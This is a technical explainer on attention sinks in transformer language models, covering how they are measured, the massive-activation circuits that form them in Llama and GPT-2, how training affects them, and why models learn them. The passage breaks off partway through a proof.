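# Attention sinks in transformers: how they form, what depends on them and how they can fail

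## What an attention sink is and how it is measured

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses an operation called attention to pass information between them. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. In most language models the sink is the first token of the input, which is often a marker with no content. Vig and Belinkov found in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) that 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, went to the first token.

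Engineers have to allow for attention sinks when they run models on very long inputs or with low-precision numbers. A model that depends heavily on one token might also fail if something disturbs that token.

### How attention works

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) shows in its pseudocode for GPT-2. The vector is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The main use of a sink is to let a part of the network output almost nothing, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

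Within a layer, attention runs in several heads side by side, each with its own learned matrices. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token it can see, converts the resulting scores into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

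Here $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The middle formula is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and scales the results so that they sum to 1. $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head has to distribute the full weight among the tokens in view even if none of them is relevant.

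The sums stop at $i$ because a model that generates text has to predict each token from the earlier ones. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so it always gives itself a weight of 1. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to. Peng, Li and colleagues note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) that Llama and Mistral models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token first, while Qwen and Pythia models do not.

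Because of the mask, later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model can store those vectors and reuse them as it generates text instead of recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows with every token.

### A worked example

Suppose a head is processing a token, and none of the tokens it can attend to are relevant. Four are ordinary tokens that each score 0, and one is a sink that scores 5. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^5 \approx 148.4$, the exponentials add up to 152.4. The sink's weight is 148.4/152.4, or about 97%, and each ordinary token gets about 0.7%.

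The head's output then depends on the value vectors. If each ordinary token has a value vector of length 1 and the sink has one of length 0.05, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.049 and the four ordinary tokens together contribute at most 0.026. The output is therefore no longer than 0.075, so the head performs a no-op, meaning that it outputs almost nothing. Without the sink, each ordinary token gets a weight of 25%, and the layer adds the average of four irrelevant values, with a length of up to 1, to the residual stream.

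The same head can still attend mostly to an ordinary token with a high enough score. If one of these tokens scored 8 instead of 0, it would take 95% of the weight and the sink would drop to 5%.

Real sinks have the small value vectors that this account requires. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its keys are shorter too, which by itself would lower its attention scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which more than compensates. These unusual keys come from massive activations, which are entries in the first token's residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical.

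### From "null attention" to "attention sink"

Researchers saw the pattern several years before it was called an attention sink. In April 2019, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* described GPT-2 heads that put all their attention on the first token, interpreted this as a "null pattern", and suggested giving models a dedicated null position. Two months later, Vig and Belinkov measured the pattern on sentences from Wikipedia and found that some heads gave the first token more than 97% of their attention. They called this "null attention" and filtered it out of their analysis as uninformative.

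*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar finding the same month in BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions and so has no causal mask. BERT's input contains special separator tokens at the ends of text segments, and more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to them. Most inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even split would have given the pair about 1/64 of the attention. In one head that linked direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator. Clark and colleagues suspected that attention to separators was a no-op, and tested this by computing how sensitive BERT's training loss was to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, where attention to separators becomes high, the loss was barely sensitive to those weights. This is good evidence that small changes in the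 weights hardly affect the loss, but it doesn't show what would happen if the separators were removed.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for the first tokens of a text, which receive a large share of the model's attention. Xiao and colleagues found this pattern while building StreamingLLM, a method for running models on very long streams of text. They traced it to softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one, and to the fact that all later tokens can attend to the first ones. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model still attended heavily to them, so position mattered more than meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 200 studies on the subject.

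### The sink rate

Xiao and colleagues showed sinks by plotting attention maps, which is impractical for a model with thousands of heads. Gu and colleagues proposed a number instead. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they take the average weight that token $k$ receives from itself and from every later token in an input of $T$ tokens:

$$a_{l,h}(k) = \frac{\alpha_{k,k} + \alpha_{k+1,k} + \dots + \alpha_{T,k}}{T-k+1}$$

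where $\alpha_{i,k}$ is, as before, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $k$ in that head. They then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{Sink}_k^{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\mathbf{1}\big[a_{l,h}(k) > \varepsilon\big]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads in each layer, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When $k = 1$, the result is the sink rate, the percentage of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds the threshold.

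The threshold is a convention. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it was reasonably strict and not too sensitive to input length, and they say that no principle determines the best value. Others have kept 0.3, and *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies it to Mamba, which is not a transformer. But Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used 0.8 to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and the choice makes a large difference. They report a sink rate of 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Peng and colleagues report 94% for the same model at 0.3. The two teams also used different texts, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but the two figures would seem contradictory to anyone who saw them without their thresholds.

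Input length affects the measurement in two ways. First, the first token gives itself a weight of 1, so the average weight it receives over $T$ tokens can never fall below $1/T$. On a three-token input this minimum is 33%, so every head in every model would pass a threshold of 0.3. Second, longer inputs spread attention over more tokens. In the worked example, a sink scoring 5 would get 70% of the weight against 63 ordinary tokens scoring 0, but only 13% against 1,000 of them. Trained heads may not follow this arithmetic, since their scores can change with the input, but Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as inputs get longer, more clearly at stricter thresholds. They therefore fixed the length for their comparisons, typically at 64 tokens.

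The measured sink rate can also depend on whether the input begins with a BOS token. When Peng and colleagues removed the token, the rate fell from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 but only from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama figures are averages over layers, and the whole drop came from the first two. From the third layer on, the rate was 95% with or without the token.

### Sink rate and average attention

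Many papers report a different quantity, the average weight on the first token across all heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) calls this "sink mass" and excludes the first token's attention to itself, because including it would inflate the result. A third measure is how often the first token receives the highest weight. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT2-Medium the first token received 52% of all attention, and the highest weight in 76% of cases, counting every query in every head.

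These numbers are easy to confuse, but a sink rate only loosely constrains average attention. If the sink rate is 99% at a threshold of 0.3, the first token's average share of attention could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token, but the 78% in their table is the share of heads above the 0.8 threshold. That is consistent with average attention of anywhere from 63% to 96%.

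Neither measure takes account of the value vectors, and a high weight on a token does not show that the head is idle. This matters because Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives a great deal of attention but carries little information. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) treats attention to the first token as one possible sign of an inactive head, and also tests the lengths of the first token's value vector and the head's output. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review, reports that special tokens in BERT appear less important once attention is weighted by the length of the vectors involved.

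### How common sinks are

Allowing for those cautions, nearly all the models that researchers have checked have first-token sinks. Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 on natural text, on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and on a single token repeated throughout the input.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
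| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

In the random-token column, LLaMA3-8B still has a sink in 91% of its heads even though the text has no grammar or topic, so the sink cannot depend on the first token's role in a sentence. The zeros occur because Mistral and LLaMA add no position information to a token's initial vector, so identical tokens keep identical vectors through every layer. Every copy then looks like a first token, and the attention spreads out among them. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps the first copy distinct.

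Sinks appear in models as small as Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They also remain after the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and the chat version of LLaMA3-8B also scores 99%. Jamba, a hybrid model in which only four of the 32 layers use attention, scores 88%. For a newer design, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token often acts as a sink in many heads.

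Studies differ on whether the kind of text matters. Gu and colleagues compared 17 sources, including GitHub code and legal documents, and found almost no effect on the sink rate. Khalil's *The Singular Anchor* studied GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models and found the strongest attention to the first token on short texts and the weakest on code. These findings can both be right. The result for short texts fits the length effect, and a head whose average attention to the first token fell from 0.9 on prose to 0.6 on code would still be counted as a sink at a threshold of 0.3.

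### Sinks in other places

The first token is the most common sink, but other tokens can be sinks too. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's early heads attend heavily to the special token at the start of the input, its middle heads to separators, and its deep heads to periods and commas. Punctuation can also be a sink in generative language models. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found sinks at later positions in the text, particularly in the intermediate layers. Transformers that process images treat small patches of the image as tokens, and Su and colleagues report that the sinks are often patches of plain background. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, the first token receives the most attention in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

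A first-token sink rate would miss all of these. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for any token that combines a high attention weight with a short value vector. Su and colleagues give a criterion based on attention alone, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds some large multiple of the average total. This works at any position, but it is even more sensitive to input length than the sink rate is. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and no token in an input of $T$ tokens can receive more than $T$. With a multiple of 1,000, the example that Su and colleagues cite, the criterion cannot find a sink in any input of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

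## How a trained model builds a sink

A sink needs a key that nearly every query matches and a value that contributes almost nothing. In Llama-style models, the first token acquires both in steps that begin in the early layers. The causal mask and the first attention layer make that token's vector different from all others. A few neurons in an early feed-forward network then add huge numbers to the vector, and after normalisation, these numbers produce almost the same key for every input. GPT-2 gets a similar result from different components.

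### Marking the first token

Llama models add no position information to a token's initial vector, so the first token's vector doesn't indicate that it comes first. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how LLaMA-2-7B recovers that information. In the model's first attention layer, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so tokens attend mostly to other tokens when they can. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output comes entirely from its own value vector, while later tokens' outputs are mostly a mixture of other tokens' values.

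After this layer, first tokens and later tokens occupy separate regions, and one neuron in the first feed-forward network separates them perfectly. The attention layer identifies a first token by the fact that it attends only to itself, so a long run of one repeated token can be misidentified as a first token. Yona and colleagues found this behaviour of the first attention layer only in LLaMA-2, but the next stage of the circuit also occurs in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral.

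Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The first token gives itself a weight of 1 in every head, so an attention layer only multiplies its normalised vector by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. Training can shape that matrix to push almost any token in one particular direction. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the tokens that did not develop them in first position were rare characters whose initial vectors had hardly changed during training.

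Periods and line breaks later in a text can become sinks in a similar way. In early heads, these tokens attend strongly to themselves whatever comes before them, so they go through nearly the same fixed transformation as a first token.

### Writing the massive activation

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations, the largest entries of the residual stream, jump in size in one or two early blocks, stay level through most of the network, and fall back near the end, when late blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward network in layer 2 produces the jump and the one in layer 31 cancels it. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the jump comes in layer 7. The residual stream is a running total, so the massive activations persist through the layers between the jump and the cancellation, which typically add 100 to 1,000 times less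 to the affected dimensions.

The feed-forward networks in these models can produce such large values because each neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input:

$$F(x) = \sum_n \text{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)\,w_n, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the token's normalised vector, $g_n$ and $u_n$ are the input weights of neuron $n$, and $w_n$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. In the neurons behind massive activations, $g_n$ and $u_n$ point in nearly the same direction. An input that matches this direction makes both factors large, so the output grows roughly with the square of the match's strength. The output vectors of these neurons have very large entries in a few dimensions, so the same dimensions always spike together and in nearly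 fixed proportions.

Very few neurons are involved in building the sink. Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they added to the BOS token's vector, and found neurons 7890 and 10411 in the second layer of LLaMA-2-7B, and neurons 198 and 2427 in the second layer of Llama 3 8B. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the channel (a single entry of the vector entering the feed-forward network) that differed most between first and second tokens, then used the weights to calculate which neurons that channel drives. They found the same two neurons in LLaMA-2-7B, and in a DeepSeek model derived from Llama they found 198 and 2427, the same pair as in Llama 3 8B. Each layer has more than ten thousand neurons, so the agreement between the two methods is strong evidence that these neurons are the right ones.

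The two 2026 papers disagree about how SiLU affects the neurons' inputs. Sun and colleagues derived the squared growth for LLaMA-2-7B by assuming that SiLU leaves these inputs almost unchanged, and noted that the details differ in other models. Mao and colleagues tested this assumption in six models and found that it held only in LLaMA-2-7B, and only approximately. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU shortened the vector of inputs by about 84%. Their own derivation doesn't need the assumption. When one channel is large enough, SiLU switches some neurons off and leaves the others nearly unchanged, and the output still grows with the square of the channel's value. The squared growth and the small set of neurons are therefore the same in both accounts.

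### From a massive activation to a constant key

A massive activation does not reach the attention heads at full size. Most current language models are "pre-norm" transformers, which normalise each token's vector before every attention layer and every feed-forward network. Llama models use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector $h$ with $d$ entries to a standard length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

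In practice the model also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which the formula leaves out.

Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, all about 1 in size. Its length is about 64, and since $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, normalisation changes almost nothing. Now suppose two of the entries are 1,000 instead. The length rises to about 1,416, so normalisation divides every entry by about 22. The two large entries become about 45, and the other 4,094 shrink to about 0.045. The two large entries now account for 99.8% of the vector's squared length, and any information about the token's identity in the other entries has almost disappeared.

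Because massive activations appear in the same dimensions and in nearly fixed proportions, different first tokens end up with almost the same normalised vector. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of such tokens in LLaMA-2-7B. It varied before the massive activations appeared and was close to 1 afterwards, which means the vectors then pointed in almost the same direction.

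The first token's key and value in each head are linear functions of this normalised vector, so they also hardly vary between inputs. They depend mostly on the few weights that multiply the vector's large entries. Training can therefore adjust them almost independently of all other tokens' keys and values, giving the key whatever direction the head needs and the value a small norm. For this reason, Sun and colleagues call massive activations "implicit parameters".

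### Why the angle matters more than the length

The score that a query gives a key depends on both of their lengths and on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q \cdot k = \lVert q \rVert\,\lVert k \rVert \cos\theta$$

Gu and colleagues traced the sink in LLaMA3-8B to the large cosine similarity between the first token's key and later queries. That key is unusually short, so the massive activation does not attract attention by making the key longer.

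A short key can outscore a longer one if it aligns better with the query. In a made-up example, a head's keys have 128 entries and a query has length 15. An ordinary key of length 15 whose cosine with the query is 0.05 scores $15 \times 15 \times 0.05 / \sqrt{128} \approx 1.0$. A sink key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.8 scores $15 \times 5 \times 0.8 / \sqrt{128} \approx 5.3$. After softmax, the sink receives about 74 times as much weight as the ordinary token.

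Not every head uses the key this way. Sun and colleagues found that in heads with sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the first token's key than to ordinary keys. In heads without sinks, the queries don't lie closer to the first key, so attention depends on what the tokens mean. A head also needs enough dimensions to keep the sink key apart from the others. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models with different head sizes, the sink rate rose from 4% with 8 dimensions per head to 46% with 128.

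Gu and colleagues describe the first token's key as a bias, a learned constant that the model adds regardless of the input. Because the key hardly changes, the sink's score depends almost entirely on the query, so a head can learn which tokens should attend to the sink.

Researchers tested whether an extra learned key could replace the first token as a sink. In models of about 60 million parameters, they gave every head such a key, with its value vector fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, the sink rate of the first token fell from 18% to zero, and the validation loss (prediction error on held-out text) barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.72. Adding a learned value without a key left the first-token sink in place. When the extra key instead had a fixed value vector of length 20, only 1.5% of heads used it as a sink, and 26% used the first token. So an extra key can replace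 the first token as a sink, but only if attending to it adds little to the output.

### Interventions on the circuit

Researchers have also changed parts of the circuit in trained models, because correlations between neurons, activations and attention don't prove causation. When Yona and colleagues set the output of the sink neurons to zero, the first token's vector became much shorter in all four models, which shows that these neurons are needed for most of the massive activation. They didn't measure how this changed the attention that the token received.

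In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the channel that triggers the massive activation is number 894 of 2,048, counting from zero. In one example from Mao and colleagues, this channel had a value of 8.8 for the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in absolute value. They also fed the second layer's feed-forward network random vectors unrelated to language. Massive activations appeared in the output when the largest number was in channel 894, but not when it was in either of two other channels. A large value in channel 894 is therefore enough to cause a massive activation.

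They then gave the model ten ordinary sentences and replaced only the first token's value in that channel. Without the change, the first token received an average of 89% of the attention in the next layer. When they set the channel to about −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share fell to about 46%.

This is good evidence that the massive activation causes much of the sink in that layer, but the channel works less like a switch than the paper's title suggests. The first token still received about 0.89 of the attention when the channel was set to zero, or to any other value from −2.5 upwards, so other channels must be able to trigger the neurons without it. To weaken the sink, the researchers had to push the channel hard in the opposite direction from its usual signal, and even then the first token kept almost half of the attention. The experiment did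 not follow the sink into deeper layers.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

Unlike Llama, GPT-2 has learned position vectors, which make the first token identifiable from the start, and its heads add a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) showed in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the smallest GPT-2 model builds its sink from these parts.

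If $b$ is a head's query bias and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are its query and key matrices, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ contains a term that does not depend on token $i$ at all. Leaving out the key bias and the scaling, and writing vectors as rows:

$$s_{ij} = (x_i W_q)\cdot(x_j W_k) + b \cdot (x_j W_k)$$

The second term raises or lowers the score of token $j$ equally for every query. In most deep layers it is far larger for the first token than for any other.

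The first layer's feed-forward network produces massive activations in three dimensions (138, 378 and 447) of the first position's vector. The key matrices of later layers map those three dimensions to a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The keys at all other positions tend to point away from the query bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 excerpts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention in layers 4 to 11 from tokens in the second half of each excerpt to the first token.

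| Change to the model | Attention to first token | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 | 50% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap their unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99% |
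| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 100% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large dimensions | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 0.563 | 100% |

The most informative comparison is between two swaps made after the first feed-forward network. Swapping the position signals that this network had transformed almost eliminated the first-token sink, while swapping the original position vectors had no effect, so later layers respond to the transformed signal. The sink doesn't depend on the token's identity either, since it remained intact when the token's embedding was erased. The circuit explains only part of the sink, because 45% of the attention remained without the query bias and 65% remained without the three sets of key weights.

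None of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. Llama models have sinks without a query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues cite transformers that have sinks but no feed-forward networks. Sinks can also form without position vectors. Gu and colleagues trained a small model with no position information and measured a sink rate of 20%, compared with 18% for the same design with Llama's usual method of encoding position. Sinks seem to form during training from whatever components a model has, so an intervention that removes the sink from one model may do nothing in another.

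### When sinks appear in training

A newly initialised model has no sink. To find out when one forms, Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models, each with about 60 million parameters (excluding embeddings), 10 layers and 8 heads per layer. The standard run used 5 billion tokens of text and 20,000 training steps. The sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and strengthened to a final sink rate of 18%. LLaMA3-8B has a sink rate of 99%, so the experiments are more useful for comparing training choices than for predicting the strength of sinks in large models.

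When Gu and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, sinks appeared later and stayed weaker, even with extra training steps to compensate. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the sink rate from 15% with no decay to 18% at the standard setting of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5. At 2.0, the rate fell to 6% and the model was much worse at predicting text. Changing the batch size made no difference.

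Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The sink rate was 19% at the lowest learning rate they tried, peaked at 52% at the learning rate that gave the best predictions, and fell to 39% when they doubled that learning rate. They suggest that the sink rate indicates how well training is going, but it is only a rough indicator because some design changes alter it without making the model's predictions worse.

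The amount of training data also affects whether a sink forms. Gu and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the text in stages from 5 billion tokens to 50 million, so that the model saw the same text repeatedly. With too little text, the sink disappeared. Models trained on small datasets also overfit, but further tests indicated that overfitting did not cause the sink to disappear.

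Other runs changed where the sink formed:

- **Random tokens.** Replacing the first token of every training sequence with a random one raised the sink rate to 27%. When the first two tokens were both random, the sink moved to the second, with a rate of 14% compared with 2% for the first.
- **A fixed token.** When the same token always appeared in the second or third position, it became the sink.
- **An unpredicted prefix.** Language models normally learn to predict every token except the first. When Gu and colleagues excluded the first five tokens from the loss and let them all attend to one another, the sink formed on one of those five, and not always the first.
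- **A sliding window.** When each token could attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, the very first token still became a sink for the tokens that could see it. Later tokens did not use the earliest token in their own window as a substitute.

The sliding-window result fits the marking stage well. The earliest token in a later window is the first one the current token can see, but that token could itself see earlier ones, so the first attention layer never marked it. The random-token and prefix results are harder to explain, because if the mask alone determined the sink's position, two random tokens at the start would not move it to the second. The mask gives the first token an advantage, but the training data and the loss can override it.

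### Gradient sinks

The circuit explains how a massive activation helps produce a sink, but not why the activation has to be so large. In the worked example above, two entries of 1,000 already account for 99.8% of the normalised vector's squared length, and making them ten times larger would hardly change the key. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that the size results from how models learn.

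During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network and calculates gradients, which show how a small change in each quantity would affect the loss. Attention weights control this backward flow as well as the forward one. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at token $i$, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token $j$ is

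$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i=j}^{T} \alpha_{ij}\, g_i$$

A sink collects gradients from nearly every later token, whereas an ordinary token receives little attention and therefore little gradient. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens that each give the first token a weight of 0.9, the weights on the gradients reaching the first token add up to about 1,843, compared with an average of 1 across all tokens. These gradients partly cancel because they point in different directions, but any component they share accumulates.

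Chen and colleagues call the result a gradient sink. They measured it in models they trained themselves, with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, and in four published models from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors.

Massive activations reduce this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. RMSNorm divides its input by the input's length, so the most it can multiply a gradient by in the backward pass is inversely proportional to that length. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradients grew enormously inside the attention layers, but normalisation then shrank them so much that the total gradient in the residual stream changed little in most layers.

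This shows what large activations do to gradients, but not that gradients cause them to grow. Training adjusts weights to reduce the loss, and nothing in the loss directly rewards small gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the causal claim with a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged. Short ones, such as those of sinks, shrink, and so do the gradients that flow back through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale cut the first token's gradient from 40 times the average to about 6 times. The sinks remained, while the massive activations became much smaller. A 1-billion-parameter model gave a similar result.

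V-scale also changes the model's output, which could have caused the difference by itself. In a further run, Chen and colleagues applied V-scale only to the gradients and left the forward calculation unchanged. The massive activations again shrank and most of the sinks stayed. This is the best evidence for the account, although it comes from a single small model, and Chen and colleagues don't rule out a role for the data, the optimiser or numerical precision. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) extends the analysis to models with gated attention.

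### Sinks without massive activations

The V-scale models suggest that sinks don't need very large activations. Sun and colleagues tested this more directly by changing how their 7-billion-parameter models normalise vectors. One design, sandwich normalisation, also normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so no single block can add a huge value. Another, DynamicTanh, replaces normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately. They also trained a model with the standard design but calculated the loss only for tokens from position 1,024 onwards. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

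| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Standard design, loss from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

The sandwich and DynamicTanh models kept their sinks with activations 7 to 41 times smaller than normal, and they predicted text at least as well. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink, so it must distinguish that token by some other means, which Sun and colleagues did not identify. These results are consistent with the single-channel experiment on LLaMA-3.2-1B, because removing a massive activation from a trained model disables the mechanism it learned to rely on, while a model trained without massive activations can learn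 a different one.

The last row of the table shows the reverse case, in which most sinks disappeared and the largest activation grew tenfold. The sink rate and the largest activation also moved in opposite directions in other runs. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the sink rate fell to 34%. With twice as much training data, the largest activation fell to 1,848 and the sink rate rose to 63%.

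These findings count against the gradient-sink account. If massive activations grow in response to the gradients that sinks collect, they should be small in a model with few sinks. The account could still fit the findings if the remaining sink heads collected unusually large gradients, or if weight decay and the choice of training positions affect the size of activations in some other way. Measuring gradients in the models with few sinks would help settle the question.

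## Why models learn sinks

Training produces attention sinks in nearly every standard transformer, even though no one designs them in, so they probably help models predict text. Researchers disagree about how. The best-supported explanation is that a sink gives a head a harmless place to put its attention when the head has nothing to add. Other researchers argue that sinks keep deep networks from blending their tokens together, label tokens for later layers, or control the size of other signals. More than one of these explanations could be true, since a large model has thousands of heads.

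### Heads with nothing to do

According to the no-op account, an idle head needs a harmless target for its attention because its attention weights must sum to 1. The survey by Su and colleagues lists this among the main explanations, and it fits some individual heads well.

One such head is in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues compare it to an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the BOS token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to BOS.

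In other heads, activity depends on the kind of text. Guo, Pai and colleagues showed in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B is active on code from GitHub but attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles. They call a head dormant when it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

To study this switching in isolation, they trained very small transformers on an invented task called Bigram-Backcopy. Every sequence starts with a BOS token. Most characters then depend only on the character before them, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one just before the trigger.

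In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward network learned to predict the ordinary characters, which need no information from earlier in the sequence. At trigger characters, the head copied the preceding character by attending to it. At all other characters, it attended to BOS, whose value vector was the shortest. The sink disappeared when Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1.

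They also found that the sink and the short value vector reinforce each other during training. A shorter value vector means that attention to BOS disturbs the output less, so heads can put more attention there. The more attention BOS receives, the more any remaining value disturbs the output, so training shortens the vector further. The same dynamics appeared in training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model.

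### A proof that some heads need a sink

These examples show that heads use sinks to do nothing, but not that they need sinks to do so. There might be a solution without a sink that training misses. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, March 2026) ruled out such a solution for one class of task.

In this task, each token is a vector with three entries that mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, followed by at least two content entries. The content is random, except that BOS has none. The trigger appears once, at a random position $j$. There the model must output the average of all the vectors after BOS, including the trigger itself, and everywhere else it must output zero:

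$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & \text{if } i = j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model's error, $\eta$, is its largest mistake at any position on any input. The main theorem is that, as the error of a model with a single softmax attention layer approaches zero, the attention weight on BOS must approach 1 at every position except the trigger, on all but a vanishing share of inputs.

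The reason is that one value matrix has to serve two purposes. At the trigger, the head must pass on the content of every ordinary token, so those tokens need substantial value vectors. Only BOS, which has no content, can have a value of almost zero. The proof assumes a weak sink and derives a contradiction:

1. BOS can attend only to itself, and the correct output at its position is zero, so its value vector has a length of at most $\eta$.
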